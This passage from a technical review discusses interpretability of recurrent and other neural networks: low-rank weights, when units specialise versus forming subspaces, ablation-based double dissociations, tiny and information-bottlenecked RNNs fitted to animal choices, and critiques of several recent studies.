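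Low rank can also improve generalisation. Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023), in *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*, trained networks to produce a time interval set by the strength of a constant input. When the input was stronger than any in training, networks restricted to rank 2 produced sensible longer intervals, whereas unrestricted networks stopped producing the required ramp. But when two brief pulses set the interval, neither kind of network could generalise beyond the trained range. Adding a constant input that indicated the range of intervals restored the advantage of low rank. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that a forced bottleneck was necessary for generalisation in a prediction task.

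These results are compatible with Hawes and Nolan's. Beiran and colleagues imposed the low rank during training, so their networks had to find a solution within it, whereas Hawes and Nolan removed modes from networks that had learned to use them. The most direct test of whether Hawes and Nolan's task needs high rank would be to train agents with different rank limits and run them at half and double speed.

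### Choosing units by their effect

The same mismatch between size and importance appeared in single units. Hawes and Nolan scored each unit by how far the most likely stopping location moved when they cut its recurrent outputs. Units with similar activity, or with similar weights in the leading components, often had very different scores.

They then chose eight of the 512 units (1.6%) by this score. Multiplying these units' outputs by factors such as 0.3 or 2.25 shifted the agent's stops predictably. Groups chosen by component weights had to be larger to have the same effect.

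Hawes and Nolan chose units for their effect on stopping and then tested them on stopping, which biases the test toward a positive result. But they calculated the selection scores with fixed inputs at a constant speed and ran the later test on agents that moved freely at random speeds, so the units' influence carried over to conditions that hadn't been used to select them.

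## When does function line up with single units?

The units that Hawes and Nolan selected had a large effect on stopping, but this doesn't mean that each had its own function. Training can give a unit its own function or spread that function over a mixture of units. The outcome depends partly on the activation function, and probably also on gates, the penalties used in training and the tasks.

### Silent units and saturated units

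A ReLU unit with a negative input outputs zero and doesn't respond to small changes in that input, so a network can leave it out of one task and use it in another. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU that behaves much the same way. At an input of −5, its output and slope are both about 0.007. A tanh unit can't have zero output and be unresponsive at once, because it responds most strongly when its output is zero. It barely responds when it saturates near −1 or 1, but then other units have to cancel its constant output.

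Tolmachev and Engel (2025) found in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* that tanh networks do use this kind of cancellation. They trained 100-unit networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units (a sigmoid unit's output lies between 0 and 1). In half of the networks, a constraint from biology made each unit either excite all its targets or inhibit all of them. In the main task, a cue determines whether the network must judge colour or motion. To see how the networks do this, Tolmachev and Engel fitted an eight-unit network to the activity and output of each of the ten most accurate networks of each type. On average, the small networks explained 71% to 92% of the variance in the activity, depending on the type, and at least 95% of the variance in the output.

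In the ReLU and sigmoid networks, the cue inhibits the units that carry the irrelevant stimulus. In the tanh networks, it pushes the relevant units towards −1 and the irrelevant ones towards 1, so that their activities cancel at the output. Suppose the cue gives one relevant unit an input of −2 and one irrelevant unit an input of 2. Their activities are −0.96 and 0.96, which sum to zero. A relevant stimulus of strength 1 then raises the sum by 0.20, while an irrelevant one raises it by only 0.03. Even a very strong irrelevant stimulus can't raise the sum by more than 0.04, because the irrelevant unit is already close to its maximum.

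The ReLU mechanism has no such limit. If the cue inhibits a unit by 1, any irrelevant stimulus stronger than 1 still activates it. When Tolmachev and Engel tested the networks with stimuli stronger than any in training, irrelevant stimuli biased the choices of the ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of the tanh networks.

The units' tuning also differed by activation function. Tolmachev and Engel described each unit by its activity across all trials and time steps, then plotted the units along the two main components of these profiles. ReLU and sigmoid units formed a cross, with many units varying along one component and hardly along the other. Tanh units formed a large central cluster with a few distant outliers. Untrained networks already showed some of this difference, and training amplified it. The tuning of single units is therefore a poor guide to what a network has learned unless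 one compares it with the tuning in an untrained network.

Tanh doesn't always favour mixtures of units. In Tolmachev and Engel's example of a three-bit memory, each output has to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input. A tanh unit that excites itself with a weight of 2 can rest at about 0.96 or −0.96, so one unit per bit is enough. A single ReLU unit can't hold two stable values, so a ReLU network needs several units for each bit.

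### Why a penalty can favour separate units

Training often penalises large weights. The usual penalty, on the sum of squared weights, can't favour single units by itself, because rotating the hidden state leaves this sum unchanged. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values can favour them, because rotation can change that sum. For example, a 45-degree rotation can turn a single weight of 1 into two weights of about 0.71, which raises the sum from 1 to about 1.41.

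Rotation also leaves a penalty on squared activity unchanged when activity can be positive or negative. But if activity can't be negative, each unit needs a constant offset to represent negative values, and the size of the offset depends on what the unit mixes. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this makes the penalty smaller for separate units than for mixed ones.

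Suppose a network has to represent two numbers, each of which is −1 or 1, and all four pairs are equally common. If each number has its own unit, both units need an offset of 1. Each unit's activity is then 0 or 2, so its mean square is 2 and the total for the two units is 4. If instead one unit holds the sum of the numbers and the other holds the difference, both divided by √2 to keep the scale the same, each unit needs an offset of √2 and the total rises to 6.

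Now suppose the only pairs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Separate units still need an offset of 1, and their total is 3. Mixed units need an offset of only 0.71, because the two numbers are never extreme at the same time, which now gives them the lower total, 2.

The two numbers are uncorrelated in both cases, so correlation can't explain the difference. If the numbers in the first case agreed 80% of the time, the totals would still be 4 and 6. The most important factor is which combinations occur at all. Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact condition for linear networks without recurrence that represent their inputs perfectly. The condition holds whenever every combination of the variables' extreme values occurs, and it doesn't depend on the strength of the weight penalty.

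The same pattern appeared in recurrent networks. In one test, linear RNNs with nonnegative activity tracked their own position and their distance from a reward. When the reward could be anywhere in at least some of the rooms, separate units tracked position and reward distance. When every room had its reward in one of two fixed places, individual units tracked both. In another test, ReLU networks produced two waves, using separate units for each unless one frequency was a multiple of the other. The same architecture and penalties can therefore produce specialised or mixed units, depending on the training data.

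Tolmachev and Engel also penalised squared activity, so their ReLU and sigmoid networks met both of the theory's requirements, while their tanh networks could have negative activity. This may partly explain the difference in tuning, but they didn't train networks without the penalty for comparison.

A unit can also look mixed because the experimenter has left out a variable. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit encoded only one object. The units for the third object would seem to respond to both of the others if the experimenter knew about only those two.

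### What gates can keep apart

Gates provide another reason to store variables in separate units. Suppose an LSTM has to keep a variable a and erase a variable b. If each has its own memory cell, forget gates of 1 and 0 do this exactly. If the cells instead hold a + b and a − b, forget gates f₁ and f₂ turn them into f₁(a + b) and f₂(a − b), so any cell that still contains a also contains b. The network could recompute a from both cells and write it back, but this takes additional connections and passes a through the nonlinearity again.

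Gates should therefore favour separate units when a task requires the network to update variables at different times. The two number units of the 1,300-unit language model fit this description, since they hold the subject's number while the network processes the rest of the sentence. But the equations show only what gates make easy. A direct test would be to train gated and plain networks on the same tasks and compare the damage from ablating their units.

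### Looking for tasks in units and in subspaces

Whether tasks have their own units has been a question since Yang and colleagues (2019) trained single networks on many cognitive tasks. Tolmachev and Engel recount that networks with nonnegative units developed clusters that specialised in subsets of the tasks, and that ablating a cluster impaired performance on particular tasks. Tanh networks had noticeably fewer clusters. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) suggested that these networks also have functional structure, but not one that lines up with the units.

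Saha and colleagues tested this suggestion with 256-unit networks that learned 11 tasks, with over 95% accuracy on each. They focused on two tasks that have little in common. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report the stronger of two stimuli. For each unit, they first compared how much its activity varied in the two tasks:

(variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

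The result is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A and −1 for one that varies only in task B. A unit counted as specialised if the value was above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning its variance was more than three times as large in one task as in the other. By this standard, 74% of softplus units and 30% of tanh units were specialised.

They then looked for a set of coordinates that would separate the tasks:

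z = Q h

They divided z into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. They trained Q so that a linear readout from each block alone could produce the right answers for its task. Q could take three forms:

- A reordering of the units, so that each block is a group of whole units.
- A rotation, so that the blocks are perpendicular subspaces.
- A general linear map, with a limit on how much it can stretch some directions relative to others, so that the blocks need not be perpendicular.

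The difference between the last two matters when the tasks use overlapping directions. Suppose task A's signal lies along (1, 0) and task B's along (0.71, 0.71). Removing (1, 0) by orthogonal projection turns B's signal into (0, 0.71), which changes its direction and halves its squared length. A general linear map can instead express each state as a multiple of (1, 0) plus a multiple of (0.71, 0.71). Setting the first multiple to zero removes A's signal and leaves B's intact.

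The real test was an ablation. On 500 new trials of each task, Saha and colleagues converted the hidden state to z at every time step, set one block to zero, converted it back and let the network continue. They summarised the damage with a double dissociation index:

index = min(A's loss without block A, B's loss without block B) − max(B's loss without block A, A's loss without block B)

The losses are drops in accuracy, and any negative result counts as zero. If removing each block lowers accuracy by 50 points on its own task and by 10 points on the other, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. An index of zero can therefore mean that removing the blocks greatly lowered accuracy on both tasks.

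| Form of Q | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best reordering found by search | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random answers are right 20% of the time. If damage only made the networks guess, the index could not go much above 0.75 or 0.8. The softplus network is close to this limit with rotation, but ablating whole units already separates its tasks well. In the tanh network, ablating whole units fails to separate the tasks, but the subspaces still give a clear double dissociation, as Driscoll and colleagues had suggested.

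Every rotation is also a linear map, so the drop from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from an imperfect search. The figures for the general linear map match the highest values across all the block sizes and stretching limits that Saha and colleagues tried, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. These networks had no stated penalty on activity, so the theory of Dorrell and colleagues doesn't directly explain why the softplus units specialised. A better explanation may be that softplus units can be silent and unresponsive at the same time.

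The choice of tasks mattered more than the activation function. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate a task that compares two stimuli from two harder versions, one with a delay between the stimuli and one with a cue indicating which stimuli to attend to. Even the best general linear map gave an index of at most 0.05 for these pairs, with either type of unit. This makes sense if the harder tasks reuse the simpler task's mechanism, because removing it would then impair both.

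### A direction that predicts a variable without controlling it

Saha and colleagues compared decoding with ablation in a separate set of ten tanh networks trained on a cued colour-or-motion task. They fitted a regression to predict each variable from the hidden state at the end of the stimulus. The resulting axes explained 77% of the variance in the strength of motion and 76% for colour, and were almost perpendicular. A third axis predicted the cue almost perfectly. Yet removing any one of these axes at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

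An axis can predict a variable well even if removing it has little effect on the output. Suppose unit 1 holds a signal s plus some noise n, and unit 2 holds only the noise. The best prediction of s is unit 1 minus unit 2, which cancels the noise, so the regression axis is (1, −1). If s = 1 and n = 0.2, the state is (1.2, 0.2), and removing its component along this axis leaves (0.7, 0.7). If s = −1, the state goes from (−0.8, 0.2) to (−0.3, −0.3). A readout that takes the sign of unit 1 is right in both cases, before and after the ablation, because half of the signal in unit 1 remains.

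Timing may also matter, because information can move between units during a trial. An axis fitted at the end of the trial may miss the directions that carried the variable earlier.

A single direction can still be indispensable. These networks choose between two outputs, so the decision depends on the difference between the outputs' readout weights, and removing that one direction would leave the network guessing on both colour and motion. Damaging one judgement while sparing the other seems to require more dimensions. With a general linear map, the separation grew with the size of the subspaces up to about 15 to 20 dimensions each. Reorderings and rotations gave an index near zero at every size. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after ablating subspaces from the general linear map.

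| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87 | 87 |
| Motion subspace | 51 | 84 |
| Colour subspace | 85 | 56 |
| Everything outside these two subspaces | 72 | 72 |

The index is about 0.28, and it could not be much higher than 0.37 because guessing gives 50%. The last row shows that each judgement relies on activity in the remaining dimensions as well as in its own subspace.

### Could a flexible map create the separation?

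A general linear map of 256 units has 65,536 entries, so it might separate two tasks by fitting chance patterns. Running the ablation test on new trials gives some protection against this. Saha and colleagues also ran two controls on the ten colour-and-motion networks. In one, they replaced each fitted map with 100 random maps that stretched the state by the same amounts but in random directions. In the other, they refitted the maps after shuffling the correct answers.

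| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Fitted to the correct answers | 0.26 |
| Random directions, same stretching | 0.001 |
| Fitted to shuffled answers | 0.01 |

The comparison with random maps is easy to pass, because a random 15-dimensional subspace contains on average only about 6% of the squared length of any given direction in a 256-dimensional space, so removing it should do little harm to either task. The shuffled answers are a better control, because they let the map adapt fully to the data and still yield almost no separation. But shuffled answers contain no real structure for the map to find, so they don't show what it would do with two variables that are both easy to decode but depend on the same mechanism. The failure on related pairs of tasks is the best evidence of this, because the map was fitted to real answers and still couldn't separate the tasks.

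Saha and colleagues did not run the random-map or shuffled-answer control on the 11-task networks, which produced the values of 0.37 and 0.47. They also chose among stages of the fitting process using a rough measure of how selectively each map damaged the tasks. This favours maps that appear to separate the tasks, although the final test used new trials.

They also don't report whether the states stay normal after an ablation. This matters more for a general linear map than for a rotation, because setting coordinates to zero can only shorten a state after a rotation but can make it much longer after a general linear map. For example, if the map's two directions are only 5 degrees apart, a state of length 1 perpendicular to the first direction is the difference between two vectors about 11 times as long, one along each direction. Setting the first coordinate to zero leaves only the second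 vector, which is far outside the usual range of a tanh network. Some of the damage could then be spoofing. The limit on stretching reduces this risk, and the small damage to the other task suggests that it isn't severe. Replacing each block with its average and comparing the altered states with normal ones would help rule it out.

The evidence for a double dissociation by subspace is strongest in the colour-and-motion networks, where the dissociation held across ten networks and passed both controls. In the 11-task tanh network, the rotation result is the more reliable one because a rotation can't stretch the state.

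### Neurons in language models

Several studies from 2026 found that single neurons in language models are more useful for analysis than many researchers had thought. These neurons are in feedforward layers and don't carry a hidden state from one step to the next, so the results aren't evidence about recurrent networks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons could account for almost all of a model's preference for the correct verb form in simple sentences. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model's specialised "expert" layers, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.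 However, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) compared 23 models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

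## What is gained by building a narrow bottleneck in?

Most of the trained networks discussed so far could spread a computation over all their units and directions, and researchers then worked out which ones mattered. An alternative is to limit the network before training it, by giving it very few units, penalizing it for the information it keeps, or capping the rank of its recurrent weights.

### A handful of units fitted to animals' choices

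*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) uses GRUs with as few as one unit to predict the choices of individual animals. In the simplest task, a monkey or mouse repeatedly chooses between two options. One option is rewarded more often, for example 70% of the time versus 30%, and these probabilities occasionally swap without warning. The network receives the animal's last choice and its outcome, and outputs a probability for each option on the next trial. Training maximizes the probability the network assigns to the animal's actual choices, so the network learns to imitate the animal, including its mistakes.

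Psychologists usually write cognitive models by hand. A typical one keeps a value for each option and moves the chosen option's value towards the latest reward. Ji-An and colleagues compared their networks with more than 30 of these models, which were based on reinforcement learning or Bayesian inference. A GRU with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while the cognitive models have 2 to 10, so a GRU could fit its training data better just by fitting noise.

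They used nested cross-validation to guard against this. They divided the trials into ten consecutive blocks and set one aside for testing. They trained on eight of the other nine and used the ninth to choose the training settings, rotating those nine blocks through these roles. They then scored the network on the test block and repeated the procedure with each block as the test. Because the test block never influences the weights or settings, fitting noise can't raise the score.

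The tiny networks predicted the animals' choices better than every cognitive model with the same number of variables. They also predicted them better than models that infer the better option optimally, so the animals were not choosing optimally. Predictions stopped improving beyond two units for the monkeys and four units for mice on a harder task, where each choice led to a reward through an intermediate state and the routes to those states sometimes changed.

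### Reading a one- or two-unit network

In a one-unit network with two options, a single number describes the current preference:

L = log(probability of option 1 / probability of option 2)

Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in L on each trial against L itself, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome. Suppose a rewarded choice of option 1 changes L by 0.2 × (3 − L). The plot is a straight line that crosses zero at L = 3, where further rewards for option 1 leave L unchanged. L rises by 1.2 in an animal that strongly prefers option 2 (L = −3), but by only 0.2 in one at L = 2. The steepness of the line gives the learning rate, so a curved line means the learning rate depends on the current preference.

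For one monkey, the curves looked more like reinforcement learning than Bayesian inference. An unrewarded choice moved the monkey towards indifference, whereas the Bayesian model treats a failure of one option as a success of the other. But the lines were curved, and at strong preferences the monkey's tendency to repeat a choice also depended on the strength of the preference. None of the cognitive models had these features.

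The state of a two-unit network can be plotted on a plane, with arrows showing where each outcome moves it. In a network fitted to one monkey's choices, the value of an unrewarded choice drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas in standard models with forgetting it drifts towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added the new drift to an ordinary learning model, that model predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the two-unit network did, so the plot had shown most of what the ordinary model was missing.

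### What the smallest sufficient width measures

Ji-An and colleagues use the number of units a GRU needs for the best predictions to estimate the dimension of behaviour, which they define as the smallest number of quantities, computed from the past, needed to predict future choices as well as possible. The estimate was one or two for most animals on the simpler tasks and between one and four on the harder one. When they simulated agents with known numbers of variables, the best GRU had as many units as the agent had variables.

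For real animals, the estimate depends on the amount of data. Adding units sometimes made predictions worse, which Ji-An and colleagues attribute to too few trials. A weak influence of the past that requires a third unit could easily go undetected in a short recording. The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to predict better than the cognitive models.

People in such experiments typically complete only 150 to 200 trials. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on all participants together, then trained a small "student" for each person to match the teacher's probabilities, since a probability of 0.8 is more informative than a single choice. For one representative mouse, this method reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. In three human tasks, students with 5 to 20 units predicted best. The tasks were more complicated, which could explain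 the higher number, but a student may also pick up patterns that the teacher learned from other people.

Limiting the number of units doesn't limit how much each one can store. Suppose a unit follows the rule h_new = (h + r)/2, where r is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise. Starting from zero, the outcomes 1, 0, 1 give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. In binary, 0.625 is 0.101, and the digits after the point are the outcomes from latest to earliest. With unlimited precision, one unit could store the entire history. A small GRU with a smooth readout could hardly use the later digits, so the number of units is meaningful only for networks with this kind of limitation.

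### Charging for information

Adding noise does limit how much each unit can store. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, introduced a network that learns how much noise to add to each of its variables and pays for precision. Each variable z passes through a channel that multiplies it by m and adds noise of variance v. The cost of the channel is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from pure noise, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

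cost = ½(m²z² + v − 1 − ln v)

If m = 0 and v = 1, the output is pure noise and the penalty is zero. Miller and colleagues call such a channel closed. An open channel, with m = 1 and v = 0.01, transmits z almost intact. If z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the average penalty for an open channel is about 2.3 per trial.

Training minimises the prediction error plus β times the total information penalty, so a larger β penalises information more heavily. If both terms are averages per trial, a variable with this channel has to reduce the prediction error by about 0.07 to offset its penalty when β is 0.03, but only by about 0.007 when β is 0.003. For comparison, guessing between two options gives an error of 0.69.

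Each of the network's five variables also has its own small update network, and every input to it passes through another penalized channel. The penalty encourages simple update rules and can favour one set of coordinates over another. Suppose an animal keeps one value for the left option and one for the right, and updates only the value of the option it chose. A network that stores these two values can update each without the other, but a network that stores their sum and difference needs both the sum and the difference for each update, so it has to keep two more channels open.

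Miller and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices. One agent kept a value for each option. After training on its choices, the network had exactly two open variables, which closely followed those values. A second agent kept a running average of rewards and a preference between the options, and used the average to update the preference. The network recovered both variables and the one-way connection between them.

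They then fitted networks to the choices of 20 rats. With β at 0.003, the networks predicted about as well as the best handwritten model, and with β at 0.001 slightly better, about as well as an LSTM. For one rat, they show how the solution changed with the price:

| Price β | Open variables | What the variables do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | mixes reward-seeking with a tendency to repeat choices |
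| 0.01 | 2 | the same mixture, plus a slower tendency to repeat choices |
| 0.003 | 3 | fast reward-seeking, slower repetition, and a very slow variable that changes how the other two update |

The number of open variables depends on the penalty for passing information through the bottlenecks, as well as on the rat. Predictive accuracy can help choose the penalty, but it may not settle which mechanism the rat uses. The best handwritten model also has three variables, including a very slow one, but its slow variable affects choices directly and doesn't change how the other variables update. Miller and colleagues say that their method produces hypotheses, which other experiments have to test.

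One such test is whether the variables also predict brain activity. *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs* (Jain, Daw and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on mouse choices, froze it, and trained a second network to predict dopamine from the first network's variables. The second network used the same variables that the first had used to predict choices. Its error was 1.66, against 1.67 for a handwritten model fitted to dopamine alone and 2.94 for one fitted only to choices. Jain and colleagues reopened the closed channels before training the second network, which makes the test fairer. But in the simulations of Miller and colleagues, closed variables stayed near zero throughout, so reopening them may have given the second network little to use.

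*Uncovering Structure Trial to Trial Variability Perceptual Decision Making* (2025) extends the method to response times, using simulated data. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, AI writes the cognitive model as a program, so there is no network to interpret. These programs often had more variables than earlier models, or different ones. The programs for rats kept separate statistics for each option, whereas earlier models updated a single preference.

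### A rank limit that networks don't use up

The third kind of limit applies to the recurrent weights. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which a second group of units tracks the activity of the first and divides the first group's input. The two tasks were tracking an angle by adding up its speed of rotation and remembering an angle through a delay of 50 to 400 steps.

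To limit the rank to r, they wrote each 128 × 128 recurrent matrix as the product of a 128 × r matrix and an r × 128 matrix, and trained the two factors. They then counted how many singular values it took to reach 99% of the sum of all the squared singular values, a threshold version of effective rank.

| Network with 128 units | Tracking a rotation | Remembering an angle |
|---|---|---|
| GRU or LSTM | 121–122 | did not learn the task |
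| Subtraction in place of division | 38–40 | 29–30 |
| Division, no rank limit | 23–24 | 23–27 |
| Division, rank limit of 8, 16, 24 or 32 | about 3.5–4 | about 2 |

The last row hardly depended on the limit. Gu and colleagues call this self-compression and conclude that the tasks need few dimensions. Two dimensions are a natural choice for remembering an angle, since its sine and cosine specify it.

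However, these networks probably started close to rank 1, so training probably didn't compress them from rank r. Gu and colleagues start the entries of both factors as positive numbers scattered around 0.31. If every entry were exactly 0.31, the product would have equal entries and rank 1. With the scatter they describe, a rough calculation still gives one singular value more than 99% of the sum of squared singular values, whatever r is. The count would then start at 1, and training would have raised it to between 2 and 4.

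Training the weights as a product also keeps the count low. Under gradient descent, each factor changes in proportion to the other, so directions that are already strong tend to grow fastest. Gu and colleagues suggest that this contributes to the gap between networks with and without the rank limit. If the task alone fixed the count, both versions should have ended with similar counts.

The comparison with GRUs and LSTMs has a similar problem. All recurrent weights in the divisive networks are positive, and a positive matrix can have one very large singular value just because its average isn't zero, which makes 99% easier to reach. The difference is much smaller for the subtractive network, which is a fairer comparison. The effective rank of ORGaNICs, another design that uses division, grew in proportion to the number of units, so division does not guarantee low rank.

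The count also gives little information about the weak modes in the last 1%, which could still matter. Cutting the trained weights down to two or four modes and rerunning the tasks would directly test whether they do.

On the memory task, networks limited to rank 8 learned faster and more reliably than those limited to rank 32, and their final error was close to that of networks without a limit. One likely reason is that many different pairs of factors have the same product. This redundancy grows with the rank r and creates flat regions where training is slow.

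### Does a bottleneck improve generalisation?

Limiting rank helped Beiran and colleagues' timing networks extrapolate, but Hawes and Nolan found that their agents needed high-rank weights at unfamiliar speeds. Rajpal and Goodman report that a bottleneck is necessary for generalisation. They placed theirs between the recurrent units and the output.

Rajpal and Goodman's network has 500 tanh units with fixed random weights. A trained linear layer reduces the units' activity to a few numbers, and a linear readout uses these to predict the next input. The inputs come from three-dimensional systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. Each system appears in a random orientation in a ten-dimensional space, with noise added, so the network receives ten numbers at every step. They trained it on many orientations of three systems, then tested it on new orientations and on three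 new systems.

Without the added layer, the network learned the training data but failed the tests on new orientations and new systems. With the layer, it did about equally well on both. The best width was ten, the same as the number of inputs, although the layer's activity occupied only about three dimensions.

A layer of width ten does not restrict what this network can predict. Without it, a single matrix connects the 500 units to the ten outputs. Any such matrix is the product of a 10 × 10 readout and a 10 × 500 layer, so both versions can make the same predictions. The difference between them must come from training. Gradient descent trains the added layer, while ridge regression, a formula that penalises large weights, fits the readout. Training the direct readout by gradient descent on the same data would show whether the extra layer is needed.

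Narrower layers did worse because a fixed linear readout from three numbers can only produce outputs in one three-dimensional subspace, and a new orientation moves the system into a different one. The network therefore needs all ten dimensions to handle every orientation, even though it uses only about three for any one of them. Rajpal and Goodman call the bottleneck necessary but leave open whether a network could generalise without learning a compressed representation.

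They also measured how well the three main components of the layer's activity predicted their own next values, and how well each recurrent unit alone predicted them. Among networks whose components were about equally predictable, prediction error was lower where single units predicted the components less well. Lower error therefore went with a more distributed code, though this is only a correlation.

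Other work suggests that networks can generalise without an imposed bottleneck. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) trained RNNs to classify points on a plane in several ways at once, and the networks formed a two-dimensional representation without being forced to. A decoder trained on three quadrants of the plane could read positions in the fourth almost as well as in the other three (a median R² of 0.96, against 0.97), and this generalisation improved with the number of classifications. The variety of tasks seems to have helped the networks generalise, as a bottleneck is supposed to do. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) recounts earlier experiments by Saxe and colleagues, in which ReLU networks generalised well without a compression phase during training.

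### Looking for a bottleneck in a language model

State-space models are language models that, like RNNs, carry a hidden state of fixed size from one word to the next. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for places where this design restricts the flow of information. They tried to find and relieve a bottleneck that training had produced, rather than impose one.

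In Mamba-130M, a state-space model with 130 million parameters, they singled out layer 20 based on their measurements. Removing it changed the output far more than removing either neighbouring layer. Within the layer, they selected parts whose activity varied strongly across texts, then zeroed each one and measured how much accuracy fell. They multiplied the activity of the 435 most important parts by 5 and that of another 155 by 2. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, without tuning for individual benchmarks.

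Layer 20 may be important, but the evidence that it is a narrow bottleneck is weak. Mohan and colleagues' first selection kept 668 of its 768 parts, and they amplified 590 of those, more than three quarters of the layer. Layer 20 also had the highest effective rank of all the layers, while one would expect a narrow bottleneck to have a low one.

The reported gains are also inconsistent. Mohan and colleagues give Mamba's largest improvement as 17.5%, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. But when they compared layers on the same test, amplifying layer 20 gave 72.5% accuracy, the same as the unmodified model. Amplifying other layers or random parts lowered accuracy, so their selection at least avoided that loss.

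They also trained a modified model from scratch, which raised the average score on one set of long-text tasks from 73% to 82%. But the model combined seven changes, including parallel memories with different timescales and a form of attention. Because they did not test the changes separately, the improvement can't be attributed to removing a bottleneck.

### From a constrained network to an unconstrained one

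If a two-unit network predicts a monkey's choices, two numbers are enough for that level of accuracy. The monkey's brain, or a 500-unit network trained on the same choices, may still not rely on two numbers. Similarly, a small network that learns to perform a task shows that a compact solution exists, but a larger network may have learned a different one.

Networks of the same size can find quite different solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes RNNs that still learned their tasks when training penalized them for resembling the usual solution. In standard networks, a linear decoder could easily read which rule currently applied, but one of the alternative networks required a nonlinear decoder. On a memory task, an alternative network held the remembered value in a changing pattern of activity instead of a steady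 one.

Ji-An and colleagues applied the plots developed for tiny networks to a larger network trained to earn rewards in a two-stage choice task. The larger network's changes in preference looked much more like those of a Bayesian model with a single variable than those of model-based reinforcement learning, which plans with a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Earlier researchers had concluded from the network's choices that it used model-based reinforcement learning. The match to the Bayesian model was not exact, because the same preference could change differently after the same outcome, depending on earlier trials. The larger network's state therefore contained more than that one variable.

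Another way is to fit the small network to the large one's internal activity as well as its choices, as Tolmachev and Engel did with their eight-unit networks. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* takes the same approach. A small circuit fitted this way makes predictions about the large network's connections, and an experimenter can test those predictions by changing the connections.
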